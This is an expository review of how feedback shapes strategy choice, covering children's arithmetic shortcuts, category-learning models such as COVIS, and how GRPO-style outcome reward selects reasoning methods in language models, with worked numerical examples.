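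Siegler and Araya addressed unconscious discovery in 2005 with an extension called SCADS*, which simulates children solving problems like 18 + 5 − 5. The simulated child knows how to add and subtract and that any number minus itself is zero. At first she calculates from left to right. With practice, she has enough spare attention to interrupt herself when she reaches the last 5, notice that the fives cancel, and answer "eighteen". This behavior looks like negation. Her attention to the right-hand numbers carries over to the next problem, so she interrupts herself earlier and earlier. Eventually she checks whether the last two numbers match before she adds anything.

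She also has to learn when to use the shortcut. SCADS* compares how often a strategy does unusually well when a feature is present and when it is absent. This comparison identifies matching numbers as a useful cue, but not the colour of the type. As in Lieder and Griffiths's model, the researchers supplied the list of possible features.

In the model, a child can use a strategy unconsciously because she can describe it only once the number of times she has used it, multiplied by its average running time, exceeds a threshold. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the threshold is 10 and calculating takes 12 seconds. She can then describe calculating after using it once. If the shortcut takes 2.5 seconds, she can't describe it until the fifth use, when the product reaches 12.5. This is why the strategy that saves the most time could take the longest to become conscious, and why a run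 of suitable problems would help.

The simulated child discovered the shortcut in all 50 runs of SCADS* and used it unconsciously at some point in 81% of them. Unconscious use of the shortcut made up 60% of the three trials just before the first conscious use, compared with 80% for real children. Like real children, the simulated child also used other strategies at the start of each new session, because the advantage of the best strategies fades between sessions in the model.

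This agreement shows that the mechanism can produce these results, but Siegler and Araya built the model to reproduce them, so the agreement isn't independent evidence for the mechanism. The threshold rule is worth testing outside arithmetic. If it is right, people should have trouble describing any very fast strategy the first few times they use it.

### Whether discovery requires failure

Many theories of learning assume that people find new strategies when they reach an impasse, where nothing they know seems to achieve their goal. They resolve it somehow and store the solution for next time. Siegler and Jenkins suggested that people also discover strategies while their old ones are working. Failure may be the usual trigger when a new strategy mainly changes the answers a person gets, but she may discover it for other reasons if it mainly gets the same answers with less effort.

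Addition fits the second part of this suggestion, since children could already get the right answers with the sum strategy. Problems like 18 + 5 − 5 fit it too, because calculating correctly always gives the right answer. In both cases the new strategy saved time, and children didn't need to get a wrong answer to discover it.

People who have succeeded with one method can overlook a simpler one. In experiments that Abraham Luchins published in 1942, people had to measure out an amount of water using three jars. If the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, a person can fill the largest jar, pour out 21 and then pour out 3 twice. Luchins gave people several problems that required this method, followed by one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The same method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but it is simpler to fill the 23-unit jar and pour out 3.

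Most people who had practised the long method kept using it, whereas people new to the problem usually found the short one. Psychologists use the term "mental set" for this tendency to stick with a method that has worked. Many people with a mental set even got stuck on a problem with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, where the long method fails and 28 − 3 works. Outcome feedback could not have helped them before this problem, because the long method had always given the right answer.

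Siegler and Stern's children probably did better partly because the shortcut was available on every problem they practised, at least in the unmixed group. For Luchins's participants, the short method didn't work on the practice problems. In the example with a target of 100, 21 − 3 gives only 18. Someone who tried subtracting the smallest jar would have learned that it was no use, and would have stopped looking for a shorter method by the time this one worked.

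Most people may miss a better method even when it is always available. In *Flexible decision-strategy improvements in children*, Schuck, Li and colleagues showed participants a patch of coloured squares inside a frame and told them to press one of two keys depending on which corner of the frame the patch was nearest. After the first 180 trials, the patch's colour also predicted the right key, but the researchers did not tell participants this. During the main task, participants got no feedback on individual answers, only a warning at the end of a block if they had made too many mistakes.

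To see who had noticed that colour also predicted the answer, Schuck and colleagues included trials with the patch exactly in the middle, where the instructed rule didn't apply. Across two experiments, 15 of the 47 children, aged 8 to 10, answered these trials mainly by colour in the last two blocks before the researchers told them about it. That is about 32%, although the paper's summary gives 27.5% for children and 28.2% for the 39 adults. On either figure, children found the uninstructed solution about as often as adults, even though they made around three times as many mistakes with the instructed rule and did worse on working memory tests.

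Schuck and colleagues suggest that children's broader attention may help them notice things that their instructions don't mention. This may be right, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 15 percentage points. In contrast, *Strategies of Knowledge Acquisition* reports that preadolescents improved their strategies less than adults did in a ten-week study of problems in the physical and social domains. Noticing that a colour goes with a key is much simpler than finding a better way to investigate a problem.

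The colour task is also not a pure case of discovery during success. In 32 of the 180 trials in each block, the patch was in the middle and the instructed rule did not determine the answer. Some participants may have started looking at the colour for that reason. The children also had much room to improve. In the first experiment, they made mistakes on 25.3% of ordinary trials under the instructed rule, but on only 10.5% in the final block, after the researchers had told them to look for a relation between colour and key. Yet about two thirds of them had not found the relation in more than a thousand trials. Mistakes don't help a child discover a better strategy if she blames them on carelessness or doesn't notice them.

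Failure should matter more when a child starts without a reliable method. In *Children spontaneously discover efficient solutions to a difficult sorting task*, Yang, Thompson and Kidd (2025) asked 123 children aged four to nine to arrange six cartoon bunnies from shortest to tallest while a wall hid the bunnies' heights. Children could choose any two bunnies, which swapped places only if they were in the wrong order. After each of six trials, each child learned how accurate and efficient their sorting had been.

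The children put the bunnies in the right order on 38.68% of trials, compared with 19.93% expected by chance. Some used shaker sort, also called cocktail sort, which Lieder and Griffiths taught to adults. Others used selection sort. Nobody had taught the children either method during the experiment. In one version of selection sort, a child compares the bunny in the first place with each of the others in turn, which leaves the shortest bunny there, then does the same for the second place and so on. This takes 15 comparisons and always works.

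Yang and colleagues found a pattern typical of one or both methods in 34.48% of trials, and 67 of the children produced one at least once. The pattern needed only a few matching comparisons in a row, so a child who started a method and then abandoned it could still count as using it. This is a reasonable way to detect first use, but it is weak evidence that she had adopted the method. The pattern could also come from a habit of working from left to right that she already had. Still, trials with one of these patterns were more likely to end in the right order, and the patterns were extremely rare under random play.

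The patterns appeared in 54.11% of nine-year-olds' trials but only 2.90% of four-year-olds', so there is little evidence that the youngest children discover sorting methods. Failure was clearly not enough to make them discover one, since they got more trials wrong than the older children and, unlike them, didn't improve with practice.

Yang and colleagues suggest that hiding the heights encouraged children to be systematic, because they could no longer sort by looking. They acknowledge that they can't show this because they didn't vary the difficulty. A direct test would give some children visible bunnies and others hidden ones, and compare what each child does after getting the order wrong with what they do after getting it right. If failure prompts discovery, children should be most likely to start using a sorting method just after getting the order wrong.

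## Rules and procedural habits in category learning

A child can usually explain a new way of adding, even if she notices it only after using it a few times. Other skills that people learn from feedback stay hard to explain even after years of practice. *Multiple Systems of Perceptual Category Learning* (Ashby and Valentin, 2017) gives the example of radiologists, who train for years to judge whether an x-ray shows a tumour but can only partly describe how they do it. Many psychologists think that people learn such skills with a different brain system from the one they use to test rules. Others think that people use one system for both.

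### Two ways to sort the same discs

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with artificial categories. In a typical experiment, a participant sees a striped disc, decides whether it belongs in category A or B, and is told whether she was right, over hundreds or thousands of trials. The discs vary in the width and tilt of their stripes. In a rule-based task, she can sort them with a rule she can state, such as "A if the stripes are narrow, B if they are wide", and should ignore the tilt.

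In an information-integration task, the participant has to combine narrowness and tilt. Suppose we score each from 0 to 100, and a disc belongs in A if its tilt score is higher than its narrowness score. A disc with a tilt of 70 then belongs in A if its narrowness is 60, and in B if its narrowness is 80. The participant never sees these scores, and "more tilted than it is narrow" means little to someone looking at a disc. *Supervisory control of declarative and procedural responding* (Ashby, 2026) describes one version of the task in which the best rule about a single feature is right for 82% of the items, while the best strategy is right for 99.7%.

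A rule-based task can involve two features. For example, "short, upright lines belong in A and all others in B" is a conjunction rule, because a person can judge length and angle separately and then combine the two judgements. In an information-integration task, the person has to weigh the features against each other before making any judgement.

### Testing rules and forming habits

The best-known two-system theory is COVIS, short for "competition between verbal and implicit systems", which Ashby and colleagues proposed in 1998. In its explicit system, a person holds a rule in working memory, tries it out, and keeps it as long as it works. After a mistake, she may switch her attention to another rule. The explicit system relies heavily on the prefrontal cortex.

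Edmunds and Wills (2016), in *Modeling category learning using a dual-system approach*, give the equations. Each rule has a salience, which rises by a fixed amount when the rule gives a correct answer and falls by a fixed amount when it gives a wrong one. After a mistake, the person picks rule *k* for the next trial with probability

*P*(*k*) = *Y*<sub>k</sub><sup>*a*</sup> / Σ<sub>s</sub> *Y*<sub>s</sub><sup>*a*</sup>.

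The weight *Y* of a rule is its salience plus any bonus. The rule the learner has just used gets a bonus because people are reluctant to give up a rule, and one other rule gets a random bonus because people sometimes try something new. If a tilt rule has a weight of 3 and a width rule has a weight of 1, she picks the tilt rule 75% of the time when *a* is 1 and 90% of the time when *a* is 2.

The procedural system learns by changing connections between brain cells, without testing rules. Cells in the visual part of the brain each respond to discs of a particular appearance and connect to cells in the striatum that favour either A or B. If a disc activates the A cells more strongly, the procedural response is A. When the result is better than expected, the brain releases extra dopamine, which strengthens the connections the disc just activated. When it is worse, dopamine drops and those connections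 weaken.

In Edmunds and Wills's simulation, a correct answer counts as 1 and a mistake as −1. The dopamine level is .2 plus .8 times the difference between the actual and the expected reward, and it can't go below 0 or above 1. A beginner who expects 0 and answers correctly has a dopamine level of .2 + .8 × 1 = 1. Once she expects .75, another correct answer produces a level of only .2 + .8 × .25 = .4, so she learns less from it.

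This is a simple solution to the credit assignment problem. The connections that deserve credit are the ones still active when the dopamine arrives, so no separate process has to identify them. But it should fail if the feedback comes after that activity has faded. Someone testing a rule, however, can keep the rule and her answer in mind until the feedback comes.

The explicit system in COVIS is less well worked out than it looks. When people find the right rule, their accuracy often jumps suddenly, and *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* reports that the explicit system failed to reproduce these jumps. Its predictions also depend on which rules the researcher supplies. Edmunds and Wills tested COVIS on six classic problems in which people sort eight objects into two groups. In one problem, black triangles and white squares might belong in group A, and white triangles and black squares in group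 B. People usually find this the second easiest of the six. When the model had only one-feature rules, it learned this problem as slowly as the one with no pattern, where people have to learn each object separately. When more complex rules were added, the model matched people's order of difficulty across the six problems.

### How early trust in rules delays the procedural system

If the two systems favour different categories, something has to settle which response the person gives. Ashby, Paul and Maddox (2011), in *COVIS*, set out a formal version of the theory in which the systems compete. The competition depends on each system's confidence and on how far its record justifies trusting it. In the version that Ashby tested in 2026, the person gives the explicit system's response if

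*θ*<sub>E</sub> · *H*<sub>E</sub> ≥ *θ*<sub>P</sub> · *H*<sub>P</sub>,

and otherwise gives the procedural system's response. *H* is confidence, meaning how far the disc lies from the boundary that the system draws between A and B. A disc with extremely narrow bars gives a rule about width high confidence, for example. *θ* is trust, which starts at .99 for the explicit system and .01 for the procedural system because people are strongly inclined to begin with rules. After each trial, feedback adjusts both:

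*θ*(*n* + 1) = *θ*(*n*) + Δ<sub>+</sub> · [1 − *θ*(*n*)] if the system's suggestion was right,

*θ*(*n* + 1) = *θ*(*n*) − Δ<sub>−</sub> · *θ*(*n*) if it was wrong.

Suppose both Δs are .1 and the procedural system has already learned the categories, so its suggestion is always right. The rule is right on odd-numbered trials and wrong on even-numbered ones, when its confidence is also lower. The confidence values in this table are invented.

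| Trial | Trust (rule, procedural) | Confidence (rule, procedural) | Trust × confidence | Response given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .99, .01 | 20, 20 | 19.8, 0.2 | Rule | Right |
| 2 | .99, .11 | 10, 30 | 9.9, 3.3 | Rule | Wrong |
| 3 | .89, .20 | 20, 20 | 17.8, 4.0 | Rule | Right |
| 4 | .90, .28 | 10, 30 | 9.0, 8.3 | Rule | Wrong |
| 5 | .81, .35 | 20, 20 | 16.2, 7.0 | Rule | Right |
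| 6 | .83, .42 | 10, 30 | 8.3, 12.5 | Procedural | Right |

The procedural system doesn't determine a response until the sixth trial, although it would have avoided the mistakes on trials 2 and 4. If both systems had started with a trust of .50, it would have taken over on trial 2. For a real beginner the delay would be much longer, because her procedural system would start with no training.

Edmunds and Wills describe an earlier version in which trust in the procedural system is always 1 minus trust in the explicit system. Trust in the procedural system then rises only when the rule fails, however good the procedural system's suggestions are. On trial 6 it would be only .17, so the person would follow the rule and make a third mistake.

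Control can also return to the rule system. If both systems have a confidence of 20 on trial 7, the rule system wins by about 15.0 to 9.5. COVIS therefore predicts that people switch between systems often, sometimes from one trial to the next. In COVIS, feedback also changes trust in the system that didn't produce the response, whereas in strategy selection learning theory (SSL) a person learns only about the strategy she has just used.

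### When feedback comes late

If the procedural system needs dopamine to arrive while the right connections are active, even a short feedback delay should disrupt information-integration learning. Maddox, Ashby and Bohil tested this in 2003, as did Maddox and Ing in 2005. According to Ashby, these experiments showed that delays as short as 2.5 seconds impaired learning in the information-integration task, while delays as long as 10 seconds didn't affect the rule-based task. With delayed feedback, nearly everyone in the information-integration task appeared to keep using rules.

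In 2005, Nosofsky, Stanton and Zaki argued for a simpler explanation of differences between the tasks, which is that the information-integration task is inherently more complex. If so, a delay might hurt performance more on that task just because people were already struggling with it.

Ashby and Valentin reply with an experiment on pigeons. The two tasks can use almost identical categories, equally spread out and equally far apart, with one set rotated by 45 degrees. People and monkeys learn the rule-based version much faster, but pigeons learned both versions equally well and at the same rate. Ashby and Valentin take this as strong evidence that people learn the two tasks in fundamentally different ways.

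The pigeon results show that the information-integration task isn't harder for every learner. But people can concentrate on the width of the bars and ignore their tilt, and perhaps pigeons can't. This ability would make the rule-based task easier for people even if they learned both tasks with a single system. Ashby and Valentin themselves speculate that selective attention may give people and monkeys their advantage on the rule-based task.

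In 2014, Smith and colleagues had participants sort six items before getting feedback on all six together. This deferred feedback impaired information-integration learning but not learning of a one-feature rule. Smith and colleagues considered this some of the strongest evidence for two systems. Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky objected in 2019 that people had to consider two features in the information-integration task but only one in the rule task. They added a conjunction rule, which also requires two features, and found that deferred feedback harmed learning of this rule as much as information-integration learning.

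The two teams had also used different items. Smith and colleagues used dot-filled rectangles that varied in size and density, while Le Pelley and colleagues used lines that varied in length and angle. Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues ran five experiments to find out which difference mattered, reported in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (2025). The table shows accuracy over the last 100 of 600 trials.

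| Items | Task | Immediate feedback | Deferred feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | One-feature rule | 85% | 84% |
| Dots | Information integration | 82% | 71% |
| Lines | Conjunction rule and information integration, averaged | 82% | 71% |
| Lines | Conjunction rule, repeated | 82% | 74% |
| Dots | Conjunction rule | 76% | 72% |
| Dots | Information integration | 84% | 70% |
| Dots | Conjunction rule, repeated | 75% | 72% |
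| Dots | Information integration, repeated | 82% | 70% |

Both earlier results held up. With lines, deferred feedback harmed conjunction-rule learning about as much as information-integration learning. With dots, it harmed information-integration learning much more, even though both tasks used two features. Difficulty can't easily explain this, because with immediate feedback people did better on the information-integration task than on the conjunction rule. But people learning the conjunction rule from dots did only moderately well to begin with, so they had less accuracy to lose.

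These averages leave out people who scored below 60% at the end. In the first comparison of conjunction and information-integration learning with dots, Edmunds and colleagues excluded 11 people from the information-integration group with deferred feedback and 2 from the corresponding conjunction group. So the table, if anything, understates how much deferred feedback harmed information-integration learning with dots.

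COVIS doesn't explain why the items should matter so much. Critics of the two-system view might blame the dots, because Le Pelley and colleagues had warned that people might notice a feature of them that the researchers hadn't intended. That feature could be the total number of dots. Edmunds and colleagues' formulas imply that, in the comparisons with a conjunction rule, a typical rectangle had about 900 to 1,000 dots in information-integration category A and about 1,800 to 2,100 in B, so someone could have sorted most of them by number of dots alone. But someone using such a simple rule should have coped well with deferred feedback, and these participants didn't.

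Apart from the delay, the deferred feedback also made credit assignment harder because participants couldn't tell which answers were wrong. After six answers, they heard a high tone for each correct one and then a low tone for each mistake. Two low tones could refer to any of 15 pairs of answers. A person who had used one rule for all six could still conclude that it was right four times. Someone trying to learn where particular items belonged would get much less information from the tones, whether she had one learning system or two. To separate the effect of the delay from that of this ambiguity, researchers could replay each item with its own feedback after the six trials.

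### Doing a second task at the same time

COVIS predicts the opposite pattern when people do a second task at the same time. Testing rules requires working memory and attention, so a second task that uses both should interfere mainly with rule-based learning. Waldron and Ashby reported this in 2001, and others have since found the same. Ashby points out that the second task interfered much more with rule-based learning even though people learn the information-integration task more slowly at first. If difficulty alone explained the interference, the information-integration task would have suffered more.

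Nosofsky and Kruschke defended single-system models in 2002, and Ashby and Ell replied that year. A single system could produce Waldron and Ashby's result if doing a second task at the same time made it harder to focus on the relevant feature. People learn the rule-based task quickly because they can ignore the tilt of the bars, so losing that focus slows their learning a lot. The information-integration task requires attention to both features anyway, so the second task slows learning less.

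Finding that a manipulation harms one task but not another isn't enough to show that the tasks depend on two systems. Both might depend on a single ability that delayed feedback weakens. Accuracy might then fall from 80% to 68% in a harder task but only from 97% to 95% in an easy one, a drop that an experiment could miss.

State-trace analysis, which Newell, Dunn and Kalish applied to category learning in 2010, tests whether a single ability can explain performance in both rule-based and information-integration tasks. The researcher plots accuracy in one task against accuracy in the other for every condition. If both depend on a single ability, the points should lie on one curve that never falls, because a condition that strengthens the ability can't raise accuracy in one task and lower it in the other. Suppose people score 88% in the rule-based task and 65% in the information-integration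 task when feedback is delayed, but 70% and 75% when they do another task at the same time. No such curve can pass through both points, so a single ability couldn't explain these results.

The effects of delayed feedback and second tasks are therefore much better evidence for COVIS together than separately. But the real results come from different experiments with different people and items, so researchers can't simply put them on the same graph. Newell, Dunn and Kalish concluded in 2011 that a single explicit system was enough. Even if the results clearly didn't fit a single curve, that would show only that learning depends on more than one thing, which could be two systems or the attention and memory that one system uses.

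### How often people switch

People seem to change their approach to these tasks much less often than COVIS predicts. In 2010, Ashby and Crossley tested this with hybrid categories, in which a one-feature rule worked best for some items and a procedural strategy worked best for the rest. Someone who switched strategies to suit each item could have got every item right. After 1,200 trials over two sessions, only 2 of the 53 participants appeared to do so. By far the most common strategy was to use a one-feature rule for every item, which is right 90% of the time.

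Ashby's 2026 paper compares this result with two others. Most people eventually adopt a procedural strategy when the categories barely overlap, but keep using a rule when the categories overlap so heavily that even the best strategy is often wrong.

| Categories | Best one-feature rule | Best procedural strategy | What most people end up using |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little overlap | 82% | 99.7% | A procedural strategy |
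| Heavy overlap | 56% | 69% | A rule |
| Hybrid | 90% | 100% | A rule |

In simulations, COVIS predicted the result for categories with little overlap but not for the other two types. With hybrid categories, at least 84% of simulated participants ended up appearing to use a procedural strategy, whichever learning rates Ashby used. People also abandon a rule that is right 82% of the time sooner than one that is right 56% of the time, so they aren't simply giving up on rules that work badly.

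Ashby proposes that people switch to the procedural system only if rules are working badly and the procedural system is working well. In one version, trust in rules has to fall below .80 while trust in the procedural system is above .75. About 98% of simulated participants then ended up using the procedural system when the categories overlapped little, 2% when they overlapped heavily and 11% with hybrid categories, which fits all three results. But the model fits them only if the threshold for rules is between about .77 and .83, so it assumes that people become dissatisfied with rules at nearly the same point. Ashby also chose the thresholds to fit these three tasks, and the result for heavy overlap comes from just 10 participants. The proposal now needs to be tested on categories that weren't used to develop it.

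It also requires the procedural system to learn while the person is following a rule, since otherwise that system could never do well enough to take over. Crossley and Ashby tested this by training one group on an information-integration task for 800 trials. Another group spent the first 600 trials on two rule-based tasks made from the same items. The researchers had removed every item that the rule and the information-integration categories classified differently, so this group sorted items correctly while following simple rules. When they switched to the full information-integration task for the last 200 trials, they did as well as the group that had practised it all along.

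In a follow-up, the researchers delayed feedback by 2.5 seconds during the rule-based trials, and the benefit disappeared. This result is some of the better evidence for COVIS, because a delay of that length doesn't usually stop people from learning rules. A critic could say that participants memorized individual items and their categories, and that waiting for feedback made those memories less distinct.

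Feedback can also affect both a rule and a physical response. In *Parallel model-based and model-free reinforcement learning for card sorting performance*, Steinke, Lange and Kopp (2020) studied 375 students who sorted cards by colour, shape or number and had to notice when the correct rule changed. After learning that they had used the wrong rule, students were less likely to repeat it if that also meant pressing the same key again. Models in which feedback changed the value of both the rule and the key press gave the best predictions for most students. The feedback for a wrong answer was the word "SWITCH", which some students might have taken to mean "switch keys". However, an earlier study of patients with brain damage found the same effect when an examiner said "incorrect".

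The finding that people rarely switch strategies depends mostly on a method that some critics of COVIS don't accept. To decide whether someone used a rule, researchers usually plot her responses on a graph of the two features and find the line that best separates the A responses from the B responses. A vertical or horizontal line suggests a one-feature rule, and a diagonal line suggests a procedural strategy. But a diagonal line may also best fit the responses of someone who remembers particular items or uses several rules at once. Edmunds and colleagues decided not to use this method because earlier studies, including one by three of them, had found that it often misclassifies people.

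### Different ways to forecast the weather

In the weather prediction task, participants see one or more cards with geometric shapes and predict rain or sun. Each card is only partly reliable; a card with diamonds might go with rain 80% of the time. Because nobody can learn much from a single trial, psychologists had assumed that people gradually learn to combine the cards without being able to say how.

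Tilton-Bolowsky, Vallila-Rohter and Arbel (2021), in *Strategy Development and Feedback Processing During Complex Category Learning*, describe a study that challenged this assumption. Some participants combined the cards, some went by whether one particular card was present, and others learned what each card meant on its own and guessed whenever there were two or more.

These strategies can produce the same score. Suppose the best possible forecast is right 80% of the time. A participant who combines the cards but picks the best forecast on only 70% of trials will be right on .70 × .80 + .30 × .20 = 62% of trials. If single cards appear on 40% of trials, a participant who has learned only those trials and guesses on the rest will be right on .40 × .80 + .60 × .50 = 62%. A participant who relies on one card will also score 62% if that card predicts the weather correctly 62% of the time.

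With these invented numbers, a researcher who looked only at accuracy would think all three people had learned the same thing. More practice could separate them, because the person who combines the cards can improve to 80% and the others can't improve without changing strategy. In the study that Tilton-Bolowsky and colleagues describe, people who combined cards late in the task were more accurate than those who learned only from single cards. Some participants also changed strategy during the task.

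The kind of training may affect which strategy people adopt. Tilton-Bolowsky and colleagues had 38 young adults learn two families of cartoon animals that differed in ten features. In one condition, participants were told each animal's family, and in the other, they guessed the family and then got feedback. More participants used several features after training with feedback.

In a brain-imaging study of the weather task, part of the striatum was active when people learned from feedback, while areas involved in remembering facts were active when they only watched. This suggests that feedback can engage the procedural system, but you can't tell from a person's strategy which system they are using. Someone who predicts rain whenever she sees diamonds could easily put that into words, yet she may have picked it up as a habit. Someone who combines several cards may be deliberately counting how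 many point to rain.

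## How outcome reward selects reasoning strategies in language models

Developers of language models write the learning rule themselves, so we can work out what it does, whereas psychologists have to infer how feedback changes people's strategies. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, which includes many worked solutions. They may then fine-tune it on worked solutions they have chosen. The result is the base model, which can already solve many problems in several ways and uses each with some probability. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities by rewarding correct answers.

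### Grading answers against each other

In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same problem. In the usual set-up, which *F-GRPO* (2026) describes, an answer earns 1 if its final result is correct and 0 or −1 if it is wrong, whatever the reasoning looked like. The algorithm then turns each reward *r*<sub>i</sub> into a score:

score<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

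Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive score and lowers it for every token in an answer with a negative score. According to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), this encourages answers that do better than the group's average and suppresses those that do worse.

Suppose a model writes eight answers, six with method A and two with method B. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If four answers are correct, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer a score of +1 and each wrong answer a score of −1.

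| Method | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | +2 |

Training therefore makes B more likely and A less likely, even though the algorithm doesn't label the methods. A phrase that appears once in each of the eight answers gets a total of zero, while a phrase that appears only in the B answers, such as "work backwards", gets +2.

In strategy selection learning theory (SSL), A and B would have been reinforced equally, because each earned two successes. Under GRPO, A becomes less likely to be used because it is right less often than the group average. If only one answer in ten had been correct, a method that was right a third of the time would have become more likely to be used.

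A correct answer has a large effect on training when it is rare. If only one of the eight answers is correct, it scores about +2.6 and the others about −0.4. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Outcome reward gives every step the same score as the final answer, so training can reinforce flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. When wrong answers aren't penalized, models also have an incentive to guess when uncertain, which *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) identifies as a key limitation of rewarding correctness alone.

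### Why a rare method spreads slowly

How fast a better method spreads depends on how often the model already uses it. To see this, we can replace the model with a much simpler learner that has one adjustable score for each method, *a* and *b*, and uses B with probability *p* = e<sup>*b*</sup>/(e<sup>*a*</sup> + e<sup>*b*</sup>). If A succeeds at rate *s*<sub>A</sub> and B at rate *s*<sub>B</sub>, the average reward is

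*p* · *s*<sub>B</sub> + (1 − *p*) · *s*<sub>A</sub>.

Plain policy gradient, the basic algorithm behind GRPO, changes each score in proportion to its effect on this average. That raises *b* at the rate *p*(1 − *p*)(*s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>) and lowers *a* at the same rate, so the gap between them grows at twice that rate. A small increase in the gap raises *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. The probability of using B therefore grows at the rate

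d*p*/d*t* = 2*p*²(1 − *p*)² · (*s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>).

The growth rate of *p*, the probability of choosing strategy B, includes the factor *p*(1 − *p*) twice. A learner that seldom tries B has few chances to discover that it is better, and raising B's score adds little to *p* when *p* is close to zero. Growth is about 640 times slower at *p* = .01 than at *p* = .5, and going from 1% to 10% takes about seven times as long as going from 10% to 50%.

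GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards can help a rare but successful strategy spread. If A always fails and B always succeeds, rewards vary little while B is rare, so the division magnifies each success. With very large groups, B's probability would then grow only about 130 times more slowly at .01 than at .5. But with groups of eight and B's probability at .01, 92% of groups would contain no B answer, and the model would learn nothing from them.

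In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Zou (2025) analyse a similar learner with any number of methods. They assume that each method's success rate stays fixed, so training changes only how often the model uses it. In practice, developers often add a penalty of strength *β* for moving away from the base model. Chen and colleagues show that the best policy then multiplies each method's original probability by exp(success rate/*β*) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If B succeeds 90% of the time and A 60%, and the base model uses B for 1% of problems, the best policy with *β* = .1 uses B for only 17% of problems. With *β* = .001, a more typical value, it almost always uses B.

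A learner may still take a long time to converge on the best method. Chen and colleagues prove that if the base model's overall accuracy is higher than the success rate of every method except the best, convergence is fast, meaning that the remaining probability of using worse methods shrinks in proportion to 1/time. With only two methods, this condition always holds, because overall accuracy is an average of the two success rates and is therefore above the lower one. So our learner with *p* = .01 counts as fast, even though it improves very slowly at first.

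The slow regime can occur only with at least three methods. The starting probabilities below follow a case that Chen and colleagues illustrate, but I made up the success rates. Together they give an overall accuracy of 49%. Training changes each method's score in proportion to its probability times the difference between its success rate and the overall accuracy.

| Method | Success rate | Starting probability | Change in score |
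|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 90% | 5% | +.021 |
| Middling | 60% | 70% | +.077 |
| Poor | 10% | 25% | −.098 |

The middling method is above average and the model uses it often, so its score rises almost four times as fast as the best method's. The best method's probability falls at first. The middling method starts to decline only after overall accuracy passes 60%. Chen and colleagues' upper limit on how long this takes grows faster than exponentially as the best method becomes rarer relative to the poor ones. They recommend first fine-tuning the model on good worked solutions, which makes the best method common enough for reward to select it.

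Chen and colleagues also compared real models before and after reinforcement learning on number puzzles, long sums and difficult mathematics problems. After training, the models used the more successful methods more often. The success rate of each method only sometimes stayed nearly the same, whereas the theory assumes that it never changes. Another language model identified the methods in two of the three tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that its categories need checking.

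### Settling on one format

Researchers usually don't know which solutions a model saw before reinforcement learning. So for *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mixtures of mathematical text that included three sets of worked solutions. Two sets solved problems with computer code, each in its own style, and the third solved them in words. They then rewarded the models for correct answers to grade-school word problems, mostly using an algorithm called PPO. A newer algorithm, GRPO, showed the same trend but was less stable.

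The models soon wrote nearly all their answers in one format. In one case, a model with 150 million parameters adopted the code style of the TinyGSM dataset during its first pass through the training problems, when its accuracy also rose most. By the end of training, its pass@64 (the share of problems for which at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct) had fallen slightly. A stronger penalty for moving away from the base model kept some answers in words, and single-attempt accuracy ended up about the same as with a weaker penalty.

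Models usually converged on the format that was most accurate at the start, even if another was more common. One model began with 28% of its answers in TinyGSM's style and 62% in the other code style, but still converged on TinyGSM's. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the other code style in the original training text, the model converged on that style instead, although TinyGSM's was more accurate at the start and the proportions were similar. The model's accuracy fell, and they call this a failure of reinforcement learning.

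A larger, billion-parameter model learned to answer in words, which was its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM's at the start. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better able to solve problems in words. That could explain the result if success rates can change during training, because a format that starts out behind could improve faster and overtake the others. It doesn't explain the smaller model's failure, since that model ended up less accurate than the one that learned to use TinyGSM's format.

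These formats may not all be different strategies. Writing a program and reasoning in words are arguably different procedures for solving a problem, but two styles of code may carry out the same procedure and differ only in how they look.

### Matching the strategy to the problem

Rewarding correct answers can also teach a model to use different strategies for different problems. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, showed this with arithmetic that wraps around at 11, as a clock does at 12. They replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols to limit how much the model could rely on arithmetic it already knew.

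In an evaluation problem, the model applies a series of steps to a known number. Starting with 5, for example, it adds 3 to get 8 and multiplies by 4 to get 32, which wraps around to 10. In an inversion problem, it has to find the starting number from the result. Forward reasoning goes through the steps in order and is natural for evaluation. Backward reasoning starts from the end and is natural for inversion, where the model can undo the multiplication to get from 10 to 8 and then subtract 3 to get 5. The model can use either strategy on either kind of problem, but with the unnatural one it has to build up an equation and solve it.

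Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems of two to five steps. Some copies were trained only on forward solutions, some only on backward ones, and some on a random mixture. All reached about 80% accuracy on problems of this length. The researchers then trained the copies with GRPO, using groups of eight answers, on problems of six to nine steps. The table shows accuracy on these harder problems before and after GRPO.

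| Strategies taught | All problems | Evaluation | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% → 58.3% | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 24.5% → 50.8% | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 47.0% → 95.7% | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The models with one strategy could get better at the problems it suited, but reward barely changed their accuracy on the others. The models with both strategies learned to reason forward on evaluation problems and backward on inversion problems, mostly within the first 40 training steps. This is feature-based selection, and the models learned it without being given the features. The relevant feature was easy to detect, though, because evaluation problems asked for the result and inversion problems asked for *x*.

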